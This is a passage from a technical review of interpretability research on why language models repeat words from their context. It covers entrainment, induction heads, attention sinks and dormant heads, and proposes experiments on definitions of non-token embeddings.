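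Their search for heads stops rewarding changes once the model ranks its original answer above the one in the context sentence, which should limit the overshooting seen in Zheng and Shi's work. They ran the search for 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the searches selected. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of each model's total. Switching them off reduced the average rise from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Switching off heads chosen separately for each relation cut the rise to 0.05, but lowered accuracy on questions with no context by 6.8 percentage points. Switching off the shared heads lowered that accuracy by 2.3 points on average, although one base model, Gemma-2-9B, lost 8.7.

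A few percent of the heads account for about half of the effect, which is less than the paper implies when it says they control entrainment. The sentence measure also mixes entrainment with induction, because once the answer has begun with "Paris is part of", the next word completes a sequence from the prompt. This problem affects every word of the sentence except the first.

### Larger models

Liu and Chu found that sentence-level entrainment generally declines as models grow. In the Qwen3 family, for example, the rise for a repeated opinion statement fell from 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. False statements of fact were an exception, as entrainment increased slightly for them.

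Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured single tokens instead and found that the trend depends on the context. The table gives the rise in the distractor's logit for the smallest and largest models in two families:

| Context | Cerebras-GPT 111M | Cerebras-GPT 13B | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
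| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 2.78 |

They explain the split with two tendencies that both strengthen with size. Larger models copy more readily from the prompt but are also better at suppressing a word that conflicts with stored knowledge. "The capital of Germany is Munich" conflicts with what the model has learned, so suppression outweighs copying. With "telescope", there is no conflict to trigger suppression, so only the stronger copying affects the result. This is their interpretation of the scores, as they did not examine any heads or layers.

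The two papers agree that large models are less affected by true, related sentences, but disagree about false ones. Kukreja and colleagues found the steepest decline for false sentences, while Liu and Chu found a slight increase. Both used false statements about the subject of the question, so the difference may come from scoring sentences rather than single tokens, or from the newer models Liu and Chu used.

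If stored knowledge suppresses copying, little should suppress it for non-token embeddings, because a model has no stored knowledge about a vector that belongs to no word. Larger models might then repeat the kind-word more often than small ones. Watkins's survey has no frequencies that would settle this.

### When the answer is missing

The fallback hypothesis is about prompts for which the model has no stored fact, and these studies mostly left such prompts out. Niu and colleagues dropped relations that were too obscure for their models, such as the archenemies of superheroes. Liu and Chu used the same filter for their factual questions. Zheng and Shi counted a case only if, without context, the model preferred the right answer to the distractor.

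The results that Niu and colleagues give for each relation still allow a rough check of whether random words gain more when the model is less sure of the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right capital an average probability of 82%, and putting a random word in front of the question raised that word's logit by 5.09. For the outside colours of fruit, the listed answer had a probability of only 6%, and the random word's logit rose by 4.35. Across all 16 relations with published averages, the correlation between the answer's probability and the random word's gain is about −0.03, so there is no sign that random words gain more when the model is less sure. For words from irrelevant sentences, the correlation is about −0.1, which is also indistinguishable from zero with so few relations. The test is weak, because a low probability for "red" as the colour of an apple may only mean that "green" has a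 share too.

The opinion questions that Liu and Chu took from the World Values Survey resemble the missing-fact case more closely in one respect, because no stored fact determines the answer to "How important is family in your life?". Entrainment also appeared with these questions. But the context sentences were long opinion statements, so the size of the effect can't be compared directly with that for the factual questions.

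The hypothesis doesn't require entrainment to grow, so the flat correlation doesn't count against it. In the invented sums for "civilian", "person" scored highest with an unchanged boost once "soldier" lost its support. But removing one competitor is usually not enough. In the questions about capitals, the distractor ranked about 37th on average, so removing the right answer alone would have moved it up only one place. The repeated word also has to outscore every other word that fits, such as "member" in a definition.

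Repetition therefore depends heavily on how well the repeated word fits the sentence. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model shows this most clearly. After a related sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris", the distractor's average logit was 10.13, compared with 6.03 for the right answer, so the model typically repeated the distractor. After a random word, the distractor's average was −0.87 and the right answer's was 4.66. The model lacked factual knowledge equally in both cases, but the distractor scored higher only when it was the right kind of word. This supports Schulz's premise that the kind-word wins because it fits the grammar, though related sentences can also trigger induction.

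A variation on the random-word experiment would measure entrainment in definitions directly. An experimenter could put the single word "Librarian" in front of both the "civilian" prompt and the non-token prompt, then record how much the logit of "librarian" rises at the end of each. The word fits the slot, and no text before it is repeated later. A larger rise with the non-token would mean that missing information strengthens entrainment. If the two rises were equal but "librarian" ranked much higher with the non-token, the difference in rank would have to come from weaker competition from other words.

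## Completing a sequence seen before

Both entrainment and induction favour "person" as the next word after "a person who is not a". Induction favours it because "person" followed the first "a" and the text ends with another "a". The strength of this effect depends on the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied.

### Two heads in different layers

If B came after A earlier in the text and A appears again, induction raises the score of B. Olsson and colleagues give the example of the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice. When "Mrs" appears a third time, induction favours "Dursley".

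A single attention head can't apply this rule. A head at the latest "Mrs" compares its query with the key at every earlier position. The position it needs is the earlier "Dursley", but a key computed directly from the embedding of "Dursley" contains nothing about the word before it. It takes two heads:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Dursley" attends one place back. It adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
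2. In a later layer, an induction head at the latest "Mrs" has a query that matches this information, so its attention goes to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" into the stream at its own position, which raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

The match depends on the token before "Dursley" and hardly at all on "Dursley" itself. The circuit therefore also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training, unlike a stored list of common word pairs.

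Olsson and colleagues checked that information about the preceding token is what a single layer lacks. They changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the keys at its own position and the one before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the head learns, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. One-layer transformers normally get little better at predicting text as a passage goes on. With mixed keys, one-layer models did get better, and two-layer models reached the same improvement earlier in training.

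The same three steps appear in the weights of a very small network. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs to look up labels in a list of item–label pairs. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the final item with the right label, and one outputs that label.

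Large models can reach the same result in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of heads that find the earlier "Mrs", copy its position, and shift that position forward by one.

### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers give it random tokens and then the same tokens again. Grammar and stored phrases are useless for predicting such text, so only copying can help. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays, during the repeat, to the token it should copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use $s$ random tokens followed by the first $s-1$ of them again:

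$$\text{PM} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} a_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $a_{jk}$ is the head's attention weight from position $j$ to position $k$. Take the sequence "lamp seven river cloud lamp seven river", with $s = 4$. At the second "lamp", the score counts the attention to the first "seven". At the second "seven" it counts the attention to the first "river", and at the second "river" the attention to "cloud". If those weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

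The score measures where a head attends but not what it writes, and some high-scoring heads lower the logit of the token they attend to. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require an induction head to raise that logit. Counts of induction heads from different papers are hard to compare because the cutoff score may be 0.3 in one paper and 0.8 in another.

Real induction heads do more than follow the one-token rule. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with an idealised version that attended only to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the heads. Adding two-token matches, where A and B together predict C, recovered another 10%. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also match tokens with similar meanings, including one that helps translate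 between English, French and German.

### Applying the rule to "a person who is not a"

The two "a"s in this phrase are different tokens in Watkins's prompt. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so the first "a" of the definition has no space before it, while the second does. An induction head that requires an exact match would therefore not match the second "a" to the first.

But a near match is probably enough. Şahin and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.84 between the embeddings of "National" with and without a leading space, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. They warn that such pairs can still teach a model to copy. If the two forms of "a" are about as similar, the head would attend to "person", though perhaps less strongly than with an exact match. The capital "A" at the start of the prompt is another near match, which would direct attention to "typical".

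All thirteen contradictory outputs listed in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* have "a" directly before both copies of the kind-word, as the induction reading requires. This is weak support, because English grammar would put an article there whatever caused the repetition. The longer copies are more informative. After "a piece of music that is not", the rule gives these predictions for Pythia 1b's output:

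| Latest token | What came after it earlier | What the model added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | "piece" (and "typical" after the capital "A") | piece |
| piece | "of" | of |
| of | a quotation mark in the prompt, and "music" | music |
| music | "that" | nothing more; the definition ends |

Once the model has repeated "piece", induction can easily complete the phrase. "Piece" has an exact match with only one continuation. "Of" has two, but a head that matches two tokens would match "piece of", which was followed only by "music". The same applies to GPT-J's "a period of time that is not a period of time". So the first repeated word most needs explaining. Induction also supports it least, because "not a" has not appeared before and the match rests only on "a", a very common word.

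In the last row, plain induction favours "that", which would begin another "that is not a piece of music". Pythia 1b ended the definition instead, so some other part of the prediction outweighed induction at that point.

Induction also favours "person" in many definitions that end differently. GPT-2-small completed "a person who is not a" with "person" for a point at distance 10, but with "member of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union" for a point at distance 2. Pythia 12b completed the same words with "person" at distance 100 and "Christian" at distance 2. Within each pair, the text before the completion differs only in the vector. Induction gives the same prediction both times, so the vector must have changed how likely "person" was relative to other continuations.

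This fits the fallback hypothesis in one respect, because it makes the outcome depend on the defined word's position. But Schulz assumed that this position holds no information when the vector belongs to no word. Two such vectors led to different endings, so at least one of them must have affected the prediction. The vector's length could be responsible, since the distances in each pair differ greatly.

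Some of Watkins's other outputs repeat a noun that induction does little to predict. OpenLLaMa 7b produced "a piece of land that is not part of a larger piece of land". The one-token rule doesn't predict the second "piece", because "larger" had not appeared before. GPT-2-xl defined one vector as "a small piece of wood or metal" for making "a small hole" in "a piece of wood or metal". Each earlier "a" in that definition came before "small", but the model wrote "piece" after the last one. In both cases, induction can explain the words after the repeated "piece" but not "piece" itself. Entrainment could explain it, and so could meaning, since "a larger piece of land" makes sense.

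### Prompts that would separate induction from entrainment

Only induction depends on the word before "person", so changing the earlier article or its surroundings should affect the two mechanisms differently. Nobody appears to have published results for the prompts proposed below. Each would follow "A typical definition of '[vector]' would be", with a vector that normally makes the model repeat "person".

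| Proposed wording | Effect on induction | Effect on entrainment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 'any person who is not a | no earlier "a" before "person" | "person" still favoured |
| 'a young person who is not a | favours "young" instead of "person" | favours both words |
| a person who is not a (no quotation mark) | the two articles become the same token, so the match is exact | little change |

If "person" remains the top prediction after "any person" in the first wording, the repetition doesn't need induction. In the second wording, "young" is a grammatical continuation, so a large rise in its score relative to "person" would be a sign of induction. The third would show how much the missing space matters in Watkins's original prompt. If an exact match makes "person" much more likely, induction probably contributes to the original output too.

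Each of these changes also alters the meaning a little. A pair of prompts that contain the same two nouns would control for that better:

> 'a person, unlike the machine, who is not a
>
> 'the person, unlike a machine, who is not a

Both nouns are in both prompts, at the same positions, so entrainment should favour each noun about equally in the two versions. Only the noun that follows "a" benefits from induction. With $z$ for a logit, the measure would be

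$$D = (z_{\text{person}} - z_{\text{machine}})_{\text{first}} - (z_{\text{person}} - z_{\text{machine}})_{\text{second}}$$

If "person" leads by 5 logits in the first prompt and by 2 in the second, $D$ is 3, meaning that swapping the articles reduces the lead by 3 logits. A value near zero would mean that induction has little effect here. Running both prompts with "civilian" in place of the vector would show whether the effect of the articles changes when the model has a real word to define.

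### How early models learn to repeat

Schulz wrote that transformers learn word repetition "very quickly" and often overdo it. The first claim is right for induction. Olsson and colleagues followed models with one to forty layers through training and found that induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is roughly the first 1% to 2% of training for their large models. The change is big enough to show as a bump in the overall training curve.

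The Harry Potter passage also gives some support for the second part. In it, "Mrs Potter" appears after two uses of "Mrs Dursley". During the same stretch of training, the model became clearly worse at predicting "Potter" there because it had learned to predict "Dursley". One passage is only an illustration, but it shows the kind of error that induction should cause.

Deeper models seem to learn how common each word is and which words tend to follow which before they learn induction. A one-layer model can learn these statistics, but it can't form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that the training curves of their small deeper models first separate from the one-layer model's curve at about the time of the bump.

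An artificial task shows the order of learning in more detail. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Edelman and colleagues in which transformers predicted sequences of two to eight symbols. The chance of one symbol following another changed from sequence to sequence, so a model could learn it only from the sequence itself. The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then favoured symbols that had been frequent in the current sequence, and finally used the pairs of adjacent symbols in it, which requires induction.

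The middle stage resembles entrainment, since a symbol becomes more likely once it has appeared, regardless of what came before it. If language models learn in the same order, a general preference for earlier words would be even simpler than induction. But a task with eight symbols and no fixed word frequencies is very different from English text.

Aoyama and colleagues then worked out when induction heads appear in models trained on ordinary text. With $B$ sequences per training step and $C$ tokens in each sequence, the number of tokens before induction heads emerge is approximately

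$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the formula's predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986. The Pythia models trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula gives about 820 million tokens. That is about 390 of their 143,000 steps, or less than 0.3% of training. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives only about 46 million tokens, but processing them takes about 2,800 steps.

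Induction heads form after fewer steps when the sequences are longer. Muşat and colleagues found the opposite in their lookup task, where the time to emergence grew roughly with the square of the sequence length. The difference probably comes from the training signal. Their network made one prediction per sequence, so a longer list only added more pairs to search through. In ordinary text, a longer sequence gives the model more predictions and more repeated pairs to learn from at every step.

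Repetition can also be hard to learn. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained models with 135 million parameters on sequences that each repeated a single symbol. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, an ordinary transformer reached only 34% accuracy. They trace the problem to the output step, which loses most of the training signal when the vocabulary is much larger than the residual stream. The vocabularies in Watkins's survey are at most about a tenth the size of the 512,000-symbol one, and their tokens typically occur in many different contexts.

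None of this shows that repetition decides the output of a trained model when a fact is missing. Models learn word frequencies and common word pairs even earlier in training, and can still use those too. A model can also learn a habit early in training and apply it in a late layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models that Olsson and colleagues studied, most induction heads were in the first half of the network, but Tom Lieberum found that those in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly began around the middle.

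### Why repeated pairs matter

Induction heads form because copying improves predictions. In Şahin and colleagues' training text, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same passage. Single tokens repeat even more often. Godey and Artzi report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training language models, had already appeared in the same stretch of about 4,000 tokens.

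Aoyama and colleagues tested how much repeated pairs matter by varying the share of training passages that contained them, while keeping the passage length and the number of passages per step fixed. More repetition made the heads' prefix-matching scores rise faster and reach a higher level, but had no significant effect on when the rise began. Induction heads did not form when only 30% of the passages had repeated pairs, or when the passages were 16 tokens long or shorter.

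In further experiments with artificial text, whether induction heads formed depended largely on how often and how reliably pairs repeated. "Mrs Dursley" is a reliable pair in a story about the Dursleys. "A person" is much less reliable, because "a" can come before almost any noun or adjective and is usually followed by a different one the next time it appears. A model that learned to use induction only where it works should therefore give little weight to a match on "a". The proposed prompts could help show whether heads discount common words in this way, since they measure the effect of the article directly.

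### Heads that copy in some contexts and not in others

A repeated noun can be redundant in one context and sensible in another. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, tested this with lists of alternatives. In one version, the opening sentence says, for example, that someone will go to France or Spain for physics, or to Germany or France for mathematics. The next sentence breaks off after "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or". Another "France" makes sense because the first mention goes with physics and the second with mathematics. In the control version, the opening sentence only lists three countries, naming one of them twice.

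People repeated the noun in 72.3% of cases after the first kind of opening and in 28.2% after the control. Most of the twelve language models also repeated it in the first case and not in the second, although models with fewer than 400 million parameters generally did worse. Pythia 70m sometimes ended the control version with "Germany or Germany", which Boguraev and colleagues call "dumb copying". One-token induction predicts this repetition, because "Germany" followed the previous "or".

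At the end of the prompt, the nine most important induction heads in Llama2-7b attended strongly to the second "France" in the opening sentence when repeating it made sense, but not in the control, so these heads apparently do not copy at every opportunity.

That result can be explained more simply, though. In the first version, the words "Germany or" had already appeared before "France", so a head that matches two tokens would find "France" without any information about physics or mathematics. The control contains no such sequence. Attention also dropped sharply when the opening sentence had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France", which means the same thing but breaks the match. Boguraev and colleagues themselves see this sensitivity to order as a sign that the heads match surface patterns.

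A separate experiment shows that the models distinguish the two mentions. When Boguraev and colleagues replaced the internal vector of an ambiguous "France" with the vector from one of the two mentions, the model became more likely to continue with the subject that belonged to that mention. So the models have the information needed for sensible copying, even if the attention patterns don't prove that induction heads use it.

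If heads in larger models mostly rely on matches of two or more tokens, they should have little effect after "who is not a", where only "a" has appeared before. Larger models would then repeat the kind-word less often, even though they copy random words more readily. Watkins's examples don't show a simple trend with size. They include contradictory definitions from Pythia 12b and OpenLLaMa 7b but none from Pythia 70m, which copied most crudely in the experiment with countries.

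### Models that can copy without induction heads

The number of induction heads in a model is a poor guide to how much it copies. Godey and Artzi added a separate copying mechanism to the output step of otherwise ordinary transformers. It gives each earlier position a weight, as an attention head does, and adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token. The final probability mixes this copying estimate with the ordinary one, as in Kuhn's cache models for speech recognition, except that the model sets the weight on copying, $\lambda$, separately for each token. The model can also use the ordinary output instead when no earlier token is suitable.

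On a random sequence repeated once, 128 tokens in total, 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying mechanism had four induction heads (heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3), while comparable models without it had 13 to 15. The models with the mechanism still copied better. When the sequence and its repeat totaled 2,048 tokens, an ordinary transformer did worse than if it had assigned every token in the vocabulary equal probability, while the version with the copying mechanism remained almost perfect. Ordinary transformers therefore copy less dependably over long distances than is commonly believed, although the two kind-words in a definition are only a few tokens apart.

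The copying mechanism could also help measure copying on the definition prompts. An experimenter could measure $\lambda$ and the weight on "person" directly, first with "civilian" and then with a non-token embedding. If missing information makes the model copy, $\lambda$ should be higher with the non-token embedding. A low $\lambda$ would be harder to interpret, because these models still have a few induction heads and can also copy through the ordinary output. This experiment is only a proposal, but Godey and Artzi have released their models, so someone could run it.

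### Training with no reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to stop induction from developing. Their method, Hapax, which they presented at the EMNLP conference in 2026, takes its name from the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. During training, the model still reads every token, but some predictions don't count towards its score. A prediction at position $j$ is left out if the same pair of tokens occurred earlier in the passage:

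$$(x_{j-1},\,x_j) = (x_{i-1},\,x_i) \quad \text{for some earlier } i$$

A word that recurs with a different word before it is still a repeat, so the model can still learn to favour words merely because they have already appeared.

Hapax not only removes the reward for exact induction but also trains the model against it, because the predictions that induction would get right don't count in training, while those it would get wrong do. For example, if "a person" has appeared earlier in the text and "a" appears again, the next prediction doesn't count if the next word is "person". If the next word is "member", the prediction counts, and the model is penalised for favouring "person".

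The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A third model, trained with the same number of predictions left out at random, reached 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training doesn't explain the drop.

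In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the Hapax model. Şahin and colleagues also examined the ten highest-scoring heads in each model. Six of those in the Hapax model lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Some prefix matching survived, possibly because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a split word. To test this, the researchers inserted the output of a trained layer containing such heads into an untrained copy of the model. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so some of a head's tendency to match earlier tokens may come from its random starting weights.

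Losing most of its induction did not make the Hapax model generally worse at using a prompt. On 34 tasks, the models saw five worked examples, such as "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing", and then had to produce an answer, such as "Cairo". The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. In some tasks, the right answer also appeared among the examples, where a model could copy it. With those cases excluded, the ordinary model fell to 15.1%, while the Hapax model scored 22.1%. On the tasks that required factual knowledge, the ordinary model scored 12.4% and the Hapax model 21.4%. The ordinary model had evidently gotten some answers right by copying, and copying may also have led it to wrong answers when the right one wasn't among the examples.

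These two models would suit Watkins's experiment, which nobody seems to have run on them. They share an architecture and training text with Pythia 1b, the model that wrote "a thing that is not a thing" 17 times, and their weights are public. An experimenter would first check that the ordinary model produces such definitions too, then count them in the Hapax model. If the Hapax model repeated "thing" about as often, induction could hardly be the main cause. If the repetition disappeared, the result would be less clear, because Hapax also teaches a model to avoid words it might otherwise have repeated for other reasons.

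## What an attention head does when there is nothing to find

Schulz gives a three-part account of how a fact goes missing before repetition fills in for it: a head attends back to the defined word, that position holds no information, and the head writes nothing. Research on real words and names is relevant to all three parts.

### What a head normally finds

According to Geva and colleagues, when a model processes a factual prompt, facts about the subject gather at the subject's last token, and heads in later layers move the right one to the end of the prompt. They tested this by blocking attention from the final position to chosen words across several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

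The early MLPs supply most of the facts. When Geva and colleagues cancelled early MLPs at the subject's last token in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words among the top fifty fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they cancelled attention there.

One of their experiments comes close to Schulz's scenario because it left the subject in place but removed the facts about it. They gave later heads the subject's vectors from an early layer, before the MLPs had added much, and attention picked out the answer up to 50% less often. To retrieve the answer, a head therefore has to find the right position, and earlier layers must already have added the facts there.

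Attention extracted the answer in roughly 70% of prompts when nothing was blocked. It still did so in 30.2% when the subject was blocked, presumably because the rest of the sentence can suggest an answer on its own. The figure fell to zero when the final position could attend only to the first token of the prompt, which is also where much of a head's attention goes when nothing matches.

These results come from GPT-2 and GPT-J, on prompts the models completed correctly. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Watkins's survey included no Qwen models.

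### Why a head can't attend to nothing

The softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so a head with no match must still attend to something. Suppose a head supplies the condition in a definition, and consider five of the positions it can attend to from the end of the prompt. All the numbers in this example are invented. When the defined word is "civilian", the head gives the first token a score of 4, "definition" 0, "civilian" 8, "person" 1 and the final "a" 0. If a non-token embedding replaces "civilian", that embedding scores 0. The last column shows the same non-token prompt if the first token also scored 0.

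| Position | Length of value vector | Weight with "civilian" | Weight with a non-token | Same, without a sink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First token | 0.1 | 1.8% | 90.5% | 14.9% |
| "definition" | 2 | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| Defined word | 2 | 98.0% | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| "person" | 2 | 0.1% | 4.5% | 40.5% |
| Final "a" | 2 | under 0.1% | 1.7% | 14.9% |

The first token is an attention sink here. It takes 90.5% of the weight when the match disappears, and because its value vector is short, the head writes very little. The weighted sum of the value vectors can't be longer than

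$$0.905 \times 0.1 + 0.095 \times 2 \approx 0.28$$

compared with about 2 for "civilian". So the head goes quiet, though not completely silent.

Without a sink, the head puts 40.5% of its weight on "person" and writes a mixture in which that word has the largest share. A missing fact would then weaken the competition and might also make the head that should have fetched the fact start copying "person". This is a more direct route to repetition than the one Schulz proposed.

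### Sinks and dormant heads

Trained models do have sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys still get high scores because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries from later positions. This can happen even when the first token isn't a special marker, so the "A" that opens Watkins's prompt could serve as the sink in models that don't add a marker.

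Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks can't be solved without an attention sink. In one such task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions, it could output zero there only by shrinking those tokens' value vectors to almost nothing, and then it couldn't output their average at the trigger. As the error approaches zero, the weight on the first token must therefore approach 100% at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

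The softmax is the cause. Ran-Milo also showed that attention with a different function, ReLU, which lets all the weights be zero, solves the same task with no sink. A smaller change would be to add a constant $c$ to the denominator of the softmax, which Miller proposed in 2023, according to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026):

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{c + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

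In the invented example, replacing the first token with $c = e^4$ would leave the other four weights the same as in the non-token column, and no token would receive the remaining 90.5%.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing too much information between positions. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) calls a head dormant when it contributes almost nothing at a given token. It reports a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

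Schulz's premise that the head writes nothing is roughly right for heads like these, but "the head attends to the word and finds nothing" is a poor description because a dormant head attends to the sink instead.

Guo and colleagues also trained small transformers to predict the next character in a sequence. After most characters, the next one was chosen according to how often each pair of characters occurs in Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The attention head learned the copying and the MLP learned the pair frequencies, so at non-trigger characters the head was dormant and the MLP made the prediction.

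This partly supports a fallback, since a simpler statistic decides the output when the head contributes nothing. But that statistic is based on which character usually follows another. In a definition, it would favour "member" after "a person who is not a". Repeating "person" is copying, which needed an active head in this task. The fallback hypothesis therefore holds only if the heads that fetch facts become inactive while other heads keep copying.

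### How to tell whether a head writes nothing

Attention weights don't reliably show whether a head is inactive, since a head can spread its attention over several tokens and still write almost nothing if their value vectors are all short. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways to detect inactive heads in 14 models. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, with heads chosen separately for each input, and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. For most models, the best criterion was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed inactive heads amounting to more than 7% on average.

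A test of Schulz's premise should therefore measure the length of each head's output at the final position, first with "civilian" and then with a non-token embedding. It has to compare each head with itself, because many heads do little on any prompt. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) finds that only a fixed subset of heads consistently contributes to the text a model generates.

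Heads in different models may behave differently when there is nothing to find. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) identifies head size as the main architectural influence on attention sinks, with larger heads forming stronger sinks. Head size is 256 in GPT-J and 64 in GPT-2-small, so GPT-J's heads may be better at contributing little to the output in that case.

### Long repetition breaks the sink

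Sinks are known to be linked to repeated words, but in the opposite direction from the one in the fallback hypothesis. When asked to repeat one word many times, some models eventually stop and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., ICML 2025) traces this failure to the circuit that creates the sink.

In Llama 2, the circuit has two stages:

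1. Heads in the first layer prefer to attend to any token other than the one at their own position. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, so its vector comes out different from the rest.
2. One or two neurons in an early MLP detect that difference and add very large numbers to the first token's vector. Later heads then attend to it heavily.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports the same timing in Llama-2-7B, where the first token's vector and the attention it receives both jump around layer 2.

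In a long run of identical tokens, the first-layer heads have only copies to attend to, so each copy looks like a first token. The neurons then amplify the copies too, and attention goes to the wrong places. Yona and colleagues caused this with about 450 repeats in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3. After only 50 repeats of "as", Pythia 12b wrote about 3D printing.

"A person who is not a person" is very unlikely to come from this failure, because it contains two copies of "person". A broken attention sink makes a model stop repeating.

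Certain pairs of different tokens, such as "Sch" and "Com", also activate the sink neurons in Llama 2, so a vector can become a sink because of what it contains. If a non-token embedding activated them, heads would attend strongly to the defined word and write almost nothing, as Schulz described. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens. The effect is unpredictable even for real tokens, as repeating "dust" or "bit" produced no sinks in Llama 2.

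### Names the model doesn't recognise

An unfamiliar name is a more natural example of missing knowledge than a random vector. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They analysed the vector at the name's last token with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

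Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

In Gemma 2 2B, two fact-fetching heads in layers 18 and 20 attended less to the last token of an unknown name than to that of a known one. When Ferrando and colleagues added a large amount of the "unknown" feature to a known name, attention to the name dropped. Adding the "known" feature raised it.

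This counts against Schulz's premise that the head attends back to the defined word. When a name is unfamiliar, the head mostly attends less to its position, rather than attending there and retrieving nothing. That is closer to drori's explanation, in which the later head can't find the defined word, but the cause is different. In drori's explanation the marker becomes too small to detect, while in Gemma 2 the name's vector itself appears to indicate that the name is unfamiliar.

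Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, raise a serious doubt about the second half of that evidence. Adding a feature in very large amounts can push the vector far outside its normal range, where its effect may be weak evidence of how the model usually works. When they repeated the original intervention on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model went from declining 33% of questions about unknown names to declining 79%. But when they set the feature to a high value that occurs in normal use, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Copying the feature's value from unknown names to known ones reproduced just 12% of the normal difference between the two groups, which was also not clearly different from zero.

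In a second experiment by Che and Li, the model answered questions about a video game more accurately when they used its common name, "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole vector from the last token of the common name to that of the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the "known" feature did not raise it at all. So the vector at that position contains what the model needs for recall, but not in the "known" feature.

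Che and Li measured answers and refusals but did not repeat the attention experiments. Their criticism doesn't affect the finding that attention to unknown names is lower, because this was observed on unaltered prompts. It remains uncertain whether the "unknown" feature causes the lower attention.

### Heads that search the prompt

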